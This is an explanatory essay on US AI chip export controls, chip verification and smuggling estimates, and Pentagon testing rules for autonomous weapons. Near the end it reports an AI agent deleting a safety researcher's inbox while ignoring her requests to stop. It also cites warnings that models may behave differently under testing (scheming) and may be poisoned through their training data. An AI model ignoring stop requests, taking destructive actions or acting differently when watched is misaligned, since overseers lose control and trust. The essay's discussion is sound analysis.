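Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which are small sums for Nvidia. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. But a chip can't respond to a ping while it is being shipped, so the method misses anything that happens between the factory and the data center. A determined smuggler might also distort the timing or get control of a landmark server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool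 than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that smugglers running a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine pings with inspections. But fake servers could fool inspectors. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro displayed non-working replicas with fake serial numbers in place of servers they had sent to China. Inspectors could expose a replica by asking a powered-on chip to identify itself, because a replica can't sign a reply. Another option is to demand that the owner send a few randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within a day or two. If a customer had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

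The government may know where a chip is but not who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent time on a chip that stays in Malaysia. Limits on how chips can be used could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that strong enough hardware would make location checks unnecessary, because a government could enforce its rules on a chip anywhere.

An agreement on training is the most difficult to verify. Suppose two governments agree to report every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, such a run would take about 320,000 chips working for 90 days. Each chip would do only about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so its own count would not reveal the larger run. Inspectors would have to know which chips had worked together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a way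 to check how chips are connected and, if necessary, limit the number that can be linked.

Beijing would also have to trust hardware that an American company had designed and a Taiwanese one had made. After the CNAS report, Withers worked on this problem in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture.

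### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress has focused on where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism must show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it can be a ping, an on-site audit or a trusted company's statement that it still has all its chips.

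The text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or location mechanisms that involve hardware changes, so it leaves out most of what Aarne and his co-authors designed. It does include a version of the reward they proposed, since Commerce must consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

The bill calls for "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can clean up first. Commerce could fix that by making the audits random.

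Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Act into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one or released the final text.

Nvidia had meanwhile begun to do some of this itself. In December 2025 it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show a data center's owner where its GPUs are. The software was voluntary and couldn't disable a GPU, so Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in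 renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations. Smugglers are also unlikely to sign up as neoclouds.

The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

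### Kill switches and other objections

Nvidia's public position has been "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act forbids these things. That is slightly overstated, because the Act doesn't ban kill switches, though it doesn't direct officials to require them and nothing in it depends on them.

The objection is much stronger against operating licenses, because a chip that stops when somebody declines to renew its license has a kill switch in the ordinary sense of the term. Aarne and his co-authors wrote, however, that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and a license that everyone knows about is not a back door. Congress may soon have to debate such licenses. Foster plans a bill for next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae's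 *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could make American chips, and the systems that use them, less secure. The harm from a flaw would depend on the feature. Someone who broke into a location system could learn where chips are or falsify reports. Someone who took over a license server could switch off data centers, which is a good reason to hold the contests for attackers before exporting chips with built-in licenses. In a follow-up for CNAS (2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri acknowledged that some designs are undesirable. Their example of a good one was Apple's Secure Enclave, which keeps unauthorized software off iPhones and helps deter theft. But iPhone users benefit from that protection,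 while a foreign buyer benefits from an export restriction only if the alternative is not getting the chip.

The proposed mechanisms seem to protect privacy better than the existing software. A ping reveals a rough location, and a trusted execution environment can report a total without revealing the work behind it. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use and how busy each GPU is, from which someone could infer a fair amount about a customer's business.

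Trade groups say mandatory tracking would cause American firms to lose more of the world market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This is a real risk if Chinese chips become nearly as good, since most buyers would rather have a chip that nobody else can monitor. For now the United States has leverage, because a customer who can't otherwise get Nvidia's best chips may accept a location check. The June text lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if untracked foreign chips become too plentiful and other measures have failed.

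A foreign government might accept tracking but still refuse to let Washington decide each quarter whether its data centers stay on. Washington's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments reason to worry about this. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions a possible solution, which is to require authorization from several parties. For example, if any three of five governments could renew a chip's license, no single government could shut down another's chips. But this would also prevent any one government from using the licenses to enforce its own export controls, so the arrangement suits a treaty much better than it suits American policy toward China.

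## What are chip export controls for, and does smuggling defeat them?

Location checks and operating licenses would help enforce US export controls on chips. The Biden administration introduced these controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. It also restricted some of the equipment for making them. The rules apply to chips from any country if the maker used American technology.

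Nvidia responded with the H800, a degraded version of its H100 that met the limits, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen, who had taken part in CNAS's first AI project. The US banned its export to China in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20 until the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. The administration allowed H20 sales again that summer. In early 2026 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much better chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

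CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the controls lack well-defined measures of success, which makes these reversals easier to understand. CNAS authors have given several reasons for the controls, and smuggling that defeats one aim may hardly affect another.

### Weapons, time and leverage

The Biden administration said it wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. A CNAS commentary published in Foreign Policy in June 2023 supported this aim, arguing that the United States could put significant barriers in the way of dangerous new military uses of computing. But the same chip can train a chatbot or help design a missile. In TaiwanPlus' *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), Janet Egan called it "virtually impossible" to prevent military use of advanced chips. If she is right, a ban has to cover civilian buyers too. It also has to let almost no chips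 through, because some military projects need far fewer chips than a frontier model does.

Another purpose of the controls is to keep the United States ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead, as it had before. The safety argument for a lead, made in Drexel's work, is that it leaves time for testing. CNAS's papers on chips mostly give other reasons for a lead, such as the success of American companies and the spread of democratic values.

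*Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, a CNAS commentary published in Foreign Policy in January 2023, gives a third reason and uses it to criticize the October 2022 controls. It argues that the power to deny China advanced chips was growing exponentially in value, so the United States should have saved it. Washington could have let Chinese developers keep buying American chips and cut them off later, when it really needed to. Cutting them off at once gave them a strong reason to build their own. Another CNAS commentary, published in Foreign Policy that October, applied this argument to AI governance. It warned that broad controls could damage American firms' dominance of the chip market, and with it a government's ability to decide who may train dangerous models.

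Three years later, other CNAS authors rejected the policy that this seems to recommend. In *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), James Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan argued that limited sales wouldn't keep China dependent, because Beijing was already spending billions on its own chips and chips alone don't lock a customer in.

The two arguments are compatible. China had less reason to expect a ban in 2022, but it now knows that Washington can impose one, and resuming sales won't change that. In the CNAS Insight *MATCHing Policy to Strategy*, Egan and Michelle Nie looked for more lasting leverage in the machines that make chips. Restricting that equipment limits China's chip production for years, whereas chip controls limit what it can buy today.

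### How many chips did smugglers get through?

Smugglers typically buy chips through front companies in other Asian countries and re-export them to China, sometimes under false labels. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper by Fist and Grunewald, estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China this way in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for the same year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

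The new figure comes from a simulation, because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Most of it rests on a simple multiplication of the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives

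75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

and that is already close to their median.

The sales figure is the weakest part of the estimate. The news reports Grunewald and Fist collected implied that each seller averaged about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, and they used that average as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 sellers would have sold only 14,000 chips in a year. They had a reason to go higher, since journalists had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few big smugglers can account for most of a market. But they acknowledged that reporters are also more likely to hear about big deals.

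Grunewald and Fist also modeled a second route, in which up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia serve as fronts. Each would buy between 10,000 and 100,000 chips and send at least 40 percent of them to China. The 100,000 figure is a guess about how many chips a front could order without attracting the press. They put the chance of this route operating alongside the first at 20 percent, and the chance that their whole framework was wrong at 5 percent. They conceded that they had probably underestimated the difficulties of smuggling because they had concentrated on how it could succeed.

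As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for banned cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000

This assumes that the other sellers had similar stocks and that no two were advertising the same chips. Some listings were probably fake. On the other hand, the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

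Grunewald and Fist made a good case that smuggling was substantial, but a much weaker case for any particular number. At one point they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but in their model that is only more likely than not.

Later evidence points the same way. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for location checks, cites more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months of 2025. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one of the 2024 deals, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips, or 80,000 over a year at the same rate. The number would be lower if many were newer, more expensive models. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, concluded that evasion was probably more common than people suspected. Singapore had arrested three people over server sales worth $390 million,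 so it is hard to accept the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, that there was "no evidence" that anyone had diverted its chips.

### Why is it so hard to stop?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made $140 million from just three reported cases. BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules willfully, so a company that asks few questions about its customers' customers runs less risk of prosecution than one that asks and gets a suspicious answer.

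Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations:

- Chip companies and distributors should investigate buyers more thoroughly, and tell BIS how they do it.
- Owners should notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad within three months.
- Chip designers should add location checks.
- Intelligence agencies should map smuggling networks and share what they find with BIS.
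- Congress should pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress should raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested.

Paying whistleblowers may be the most promising of these. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, but an employee of a Malaysian distributor may know where a shipment went. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which Grunewald and Fist used as their model, whistleblowers get 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. For a $200 million fine, that would be at least $20 million, which is probably enough to persuade someone to report their employer. The notification rule is useful mostly against careless companies, since a smuggler can lie. Location checks would strengthen it by letting BIS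 test what owners report.

### How much did smuggling help China?

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Other sources of compute were larger.

| Source of chips, 2024 | Estimated number | How China got them |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | About 140,000 | Illegally |
| Nvidia H20s | 1 million | Legally at the time |
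| Huawei chips containing parts made by TSMC in Taiwan | 750,000 to 1.125 million | In apparent breach of US rules; officials were investigating TSMC |

The chips aren't equally good, and the H20 is much better at running models than training them. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the TSMC-made chips at the equivalent of about a million H100s, seven times the median smuggling estimate. RAND also describes a Chinese company under US restrictions that built physical bridges to unrestricted facilities to get access to chipmaking equipment.

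A share of compute can be converted roughly into time. If China's compute doubled every seven months, the rate Scharre used for the largest models, losing a share s of it would set China back by

7 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months

Smuggling was worth about one month at the median share of 10 percent, and about five months at 40 percent. By the same method, the H200 decision looks more important. A report that Egan discussed with TaiwanPlus found that China could buy twice as much computing power in H200s as it could make at home. Adding that to its own production would triple the total, which is worth about 11 months. These figures leave out the chips China already had and the rate at which algorithms improve, so they are useful mainly for comparing smuggling with the H200 decision.

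Smuggling matters more if one company gets most of the chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 140,000 chips could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is close to Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Smuggling on this scale doesn't come near to closing the gap between the two countries, but it could give one Chinese developer enough compute for a frontier model in 2025. Smuggling also undermines the military reason for the controls, since an army that needs a few hundred chips can evidently get them. And it weakens a government's power to cut China off, because the government can't cut off people who buy illegally.

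### Renting chips and copying models

After 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in data centers outside China instead of smuggling them in, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill still needed Senate approval.

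In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule without waiting for that law, and a CNAS Insight by Michelle Nie Duncan examined it the same month. The rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for a year, 750 H100s would do slightly under 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for research and small models but not for training frontier models.

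Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to five more countries (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil), with an exception for American companies. The rule formally ended Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce that system.

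The rule may not survive in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had lobbied for the House bill, apparently assuming it needed new powers. It now says its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

Chinese developers can also copy the capabilities of American models. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum described campaigns to extract these capabilities through unauthorized access, which they treated as a way around the chip controls. Distillation gives a developer the benefit of compute it could not have bought, and customs checks can't stop it. The controls may even encourage distillation, since it is most valuable to developers that are short of chips.

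### The case against the controls

Critics think the controls have backfired. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use memory more efficiently and to train on synthetic data. It compares them with Huawei, which surprised American officials with a 5G phone in 2023 despite restrictions. It also argues that countries now compete to spread AI through their economies, for which small models are often good enough. If so, the controls restrict something that is becoming less important. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) starts from the opposite premise, that breakthroughs depend on vast numbers of chips in massive data centers. Both could be right, because a country can benefit greatly from small models while the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the biggest ones.

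The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* estimates that export controls cost chip firms hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. It cites China's retaliatory bans on critical minerals and rare earths as another harm. It also argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, which won't help write them while the United States is trying to hold it back. It warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered.

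DeepSeek, the critics' favorite example, is weak evidence for their case. The company trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, its parent firm had earlier held one of the five largest stocks of chips of any company in China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

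China is also a long way from making enough chips of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes very fast growth at Huawei but still projects that its output will fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. David Feith, a supporter of the controls, cited figures in June 2026 testimony that put Huawei's output that year at between 1 and 2.3 percent of American production. Huawei is still growing quickly. A US official said it could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and it planned 600,000 of its best model for 2026, according to CEPA. These figures don't show how fast Huawei would have grown if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia, and the warning from 2023 may well have been right on that question.

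The controls cost little in lost sales in 2026 because American companies wanted every chip Nvidia could make. When uncertainty over the rules stalled H200 sales to China in March, Nvidia used the manufacturing capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips, which already had American buyers. Sanders, Egan and Madigan concluded that each chip exported to China was one fewer for the United States and its allies, since even older chips use the same scarce factory capacity and memory. CNAS's argument is persuasive while the shortage lasts, but it would be much weaker once supply caught up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive expected to happen in 2027.

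In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to further talks on AI with the controls still in place, so the controls don't rule out talks. But the controls could still make Chinese officials less willing to disclose anything useful about safety.

### What if the lead were only a few months?

For some kinds of model, the US lead over China has already been as short as a few months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the reasoning model it most resembled. A lead in chips doesn't automatically produce an equal lead in models, because developers can copy ideas, distill models and write better algorithms.

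A lead of even a few months would be enough for some safety work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in August 2026 lasted weeks, and a four-month lead would have been several times as long. It would also leave time for outside testers to examine a model before release. A lead that short would not be enough if the work took years, for instance if researchers had to find a new way to detect scheming before anyone could safely train the next model. In that case the United States would need either a much longer lead or an agreement that made China wait too.

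A short lead is also risky to use. If American intelligence can measure the gap only to within three months, an estimated four-month lead might be anywhere from one month to seven. A cautious government would have to plan for one month, and would probably be reluctant to ask its companies to stop at all.

In *Red Lines*, Remler counted at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI systems. An American lead over them doesn't stop them from releasing dangerous models. Suppose an American model becomes able in January to help someone make a pathogen, and in May a Chinese developer releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. Safeguards on the American model would protect the public for four months. That time is useful if the government spends it screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing vulnerable software, but testing the American model more thoroughly wouldn't reduce the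 risk from the Chinese one.

The controls also don't require anyone to use the lead for safety. Sanders, Egan and Madigan wanted American companies to have more chips partly so that they could train better models sooner, and a company that does this may not spend any more time on testing. If the purpose is to gain time, Washington would also have to require all the leading American developers to test their models, so that none falls behind the others by taking the time to do it.

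## How should the Pentagon test AI and limit autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon has required testing of its own autonomous weapons since 2012, though the federal government has no general rule requiring AI companies to test their models. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the requirement as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, before he joined CNAS.

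The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive aims to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", such as an attack on a friendly aircraft.

The Pentagon issued a revised version of its directive on autonomous weapons on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, formerly research director of CNAS's AI task force, was by then running the office that receives requests for review. Breaking Defense reported that he told reporters the changes were "relatively minor" and that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, went through the new text almost line by line and found a few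 changes that were more significant.

### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

Autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision kept this phrase, which American diplomats had long relied on at the United Nations. The phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander who launches a weapon knowing what it will look for, where and for how long may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each shot.

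People inside the Pentagon have misunderstood its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a colonel who worked on defenses against drones said that policy required a person to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Five years later, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official made much the same mistake, citing the directive as proof that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

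The glossary defines "operator" as a person but doesn't define "appropriate". Officials instead check a list of requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in and switch it off. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre concluded that the department can't field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and area.

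The revision also softened the 2012 requirement that testing "ensure" a weapon would work as expected. Testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

### Which weapons need senior review?

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons at two stages, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

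| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone whose remote pilot picks every target | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised system that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No | Exempt as local defense against equipment |
| The same system on an uncrewed ship | No, but yes before 2023 | The revision added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Autonomous jammer aimed at enemy radios | No | Non-lethal, and aimed at equipment |
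| Loitering munition that hunts for any tank of a certain model | Yes | The operator has chosen a type of target, not particular tanks |
| Autonomous weapon that attacks people | Yes | No exemption covers it |
| Approved weapon with a substantially different algorithm, target set or environment | Yes, again | The earlier approval no longer covers it |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | Outside the directive |

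The tank-hunting munition needs review because of the revision's definition of a "specific target group", which Scharre considered the most significant clarification in the revision. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects such a group, for example a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of tanks doesn't count.

None of these weapons is forbidden, so the Pentagon can field one that chooses human targets by itself if the officials approve and the lawyers find no problem. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Until 2023 the approving officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can.

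The exemptions probably matter more than the waiver. A Patriot battery protecting troops seems to qualify as local defense, so senior review might not have caught the faults behind the 2003 shootdowns. Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing, so a lot depends on how good the tests are.

### Why isn't one round of tests enough?

Josh Wallin studied the Pentagon's testing in CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025). A military can test a sample of artillery shells, accept the design and expect later shells to behave like the ones it fired. AI is harder to test this way because its behavior depends heavily on its training data, and often nobody can explain its choices. A tester who doesn't know why a system succeeded can't be sure it will succeed elsewhere. Retraining can also change a system's behavior, so old test results may no longer apply.

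Consider a drone that recognizes tanks, with invented numbers. In the tests, 90 percent of the tanks stand on open ground, where the drone identifies 97 percent of them correctly. The other 10 percent are under trees, where it manages 70 percent. Its overall score is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70 ≈ 94 percent

and it passes. The Army then sends it to a forest in winter. Only 20 percent of the tanks there are in the open, 50 percent are under trees, and 30 percent are under trees and snow-covered netting, which nobody tested. If the drone identifies 40 percent of those, its score becomes

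0.2 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 ≈ 66 percent

Nothing in the drone has broken. The testers measured it accurately, but for a different war.

They could run more tests, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical. To be 95 percent confident that the drone makes a given mistake less than once in 1,000 tries, they need about 3,000 tries in a row without that mistake. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three times of day, four degrees of concealment and ten types of vehicle make 2,400 combinations. Testing each one that thoroughly would take 7.2 million tries, and they might have to repeat them all after retraining the drone.

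Random sampling doesn't solve this. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, points out that even without an adversary, testers are unlikely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each condition. A real enemy would also look for the netting that works best.

Test ranges have limits too. The developer of a self-driving car can test it on the same roads its customers use, but as the National Academies noted, a system that classifies enemy radar signals can't have constant access to the signals of future threats. Simulation can fill some of these gaps if simulated conditions, such as snow, resemble real ones closely enough to cause the same mistakes.

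Wallin made eight recommendations, several of which would have helped with the imaginary drone. He wanted the military to place operators with developers early on, where they might have explained that tank crews hide under trees. Contractors and testers would share validated simulation tools, including models of enemy threats, instead of each building their own. Testers, operators and program offices would keep revising their measures of success, because a drone that scores well on pictures doesn't always do well on missions.

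He also wanted contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, since testers may not know about "hidden AI". And he thought safety rules for tests should account for drones having no pilot on board who could die in a crash, which would let testers work faster.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar weaknesses in the Pentagon's own policies, which didn't consistently call for involving testers early, testing repeatedly or collecting feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases did better.

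A more up-to-date guidebook from the Department of Defense (2026) recommends continuous testing, certifying systems for particular tasks, and "runtime assurance", which means checking a system's behavior while it operates. The Army might certify the drone for open ground but not for forests, and an onboard monitor could stop the drone from firing when a scene looks unlike anything in its tests. But the monitor could fail to detect an unfamiliar scene, so it would need testing too.

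### What if two drones disagree?

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), Wallin's follow-up report, is about how weapons that work well separately can still fail together. In its opening scenario, set in 2035, a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers after what looks like an enemy tank. One identifies it as a tank, while the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Their batteries are running low, and jamming prevents any human from resolving the disagreement.

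Suppose that each drone recognizes an enemy tank 90 percent of the time and mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 5 percent of the time, and that the drones' errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of attacking an enemy tank | Chance of attacking a friendly vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack if either drone identifies an enemy | 99 percent | 9.75 percent |
| Attack only if both do | 81 percent | 0.25 percent |

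If nobody chooses a rule and each drone acts on its own classification, the outcome is the same as in the first row. The military would then have accepted the higher risk of friendly fire without deciding to. In Wallin's scenario, if friend and enemy were equally likely at the start, the vehicle still has about a one in three chance of being friendly after the drones disagree.

Wallin therefore wanted the Pentagon to explore "behavioral standards" for autonomous systems, like the procedures human crews learn. Existing standards mostly cover how machines communicate, but two drones can exchange data perfectly and still reach different conclusions. He also wanted testers to certify that systems can work together before the military uses them in combat.

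Buying from different manufacturers causes such disagreements, but it also makes agreement more reassuring, because drones with the same software would share its faults.

### Can the Pentagon test a general-purpose model?

Unlike the imaginary drone, which has one job, a language model might draft a supply order in the morning and summarize intelligence about submarines in the afternoon, so testers can't list the conditions it will meet. Scharre warned in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, his March 2026 commentary for CNAS, that such a model might make things up or give analysts only the information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. An adversary could poison its training data or plant false information where the model will find it. Models that act on their own bring further problems. One AI agent deleted the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta while ignoring her requests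 to stop.

Scharre's warning about scheming also applies to the Pentagon's testing. A single acceptance test is of little use if a model may behave differently during testing, so the monitoring he called for matters at least as much as the evaluation.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't help much with any of this because it covers only weapons. A model that merely advises an analyst which building to strike seems to fall outside it, although the analyst may have little else to go on. The directive also leaves a gap by excluding cyber weapons. Scharre compared Stuxnet, which infected computers in 150 countries but had safeguards that prevented collateral damage, with Russia's 2017 NotPetya worm, which had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage.

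He was writing during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department believed it needed the company's Claude model without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of domestic mass surveillance and of autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill. Amodei's position on these weapons was stricter than government policy, since the directive lets senior officials approve them.

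It is reasonable to argue that elected governments should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to change them through its terms of service. But that argument is stronger if the government has adequate rules of its own. Scharre thought the feud was less fundamental than the question of how humans would keep control of warfare at machine speed.

### How did Pentagon policy change in 2025 and 2026?

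In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that GAO warned troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO found that the cuts included staff who assess individual weapons programs.

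By February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing however the Pentagon buys a weapon, but the independent office wasn't checking about six in seven of the fast-track programs. Many of those programs may have nothing to do with AI. The armed services also have their own testers, but the services have reasons to want their weapons to pass.

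The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" fighting force. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's October report on ten AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten positions.

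Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the answers about monitoring are worrying, because a system that passed its tests can still fail when conditions change.

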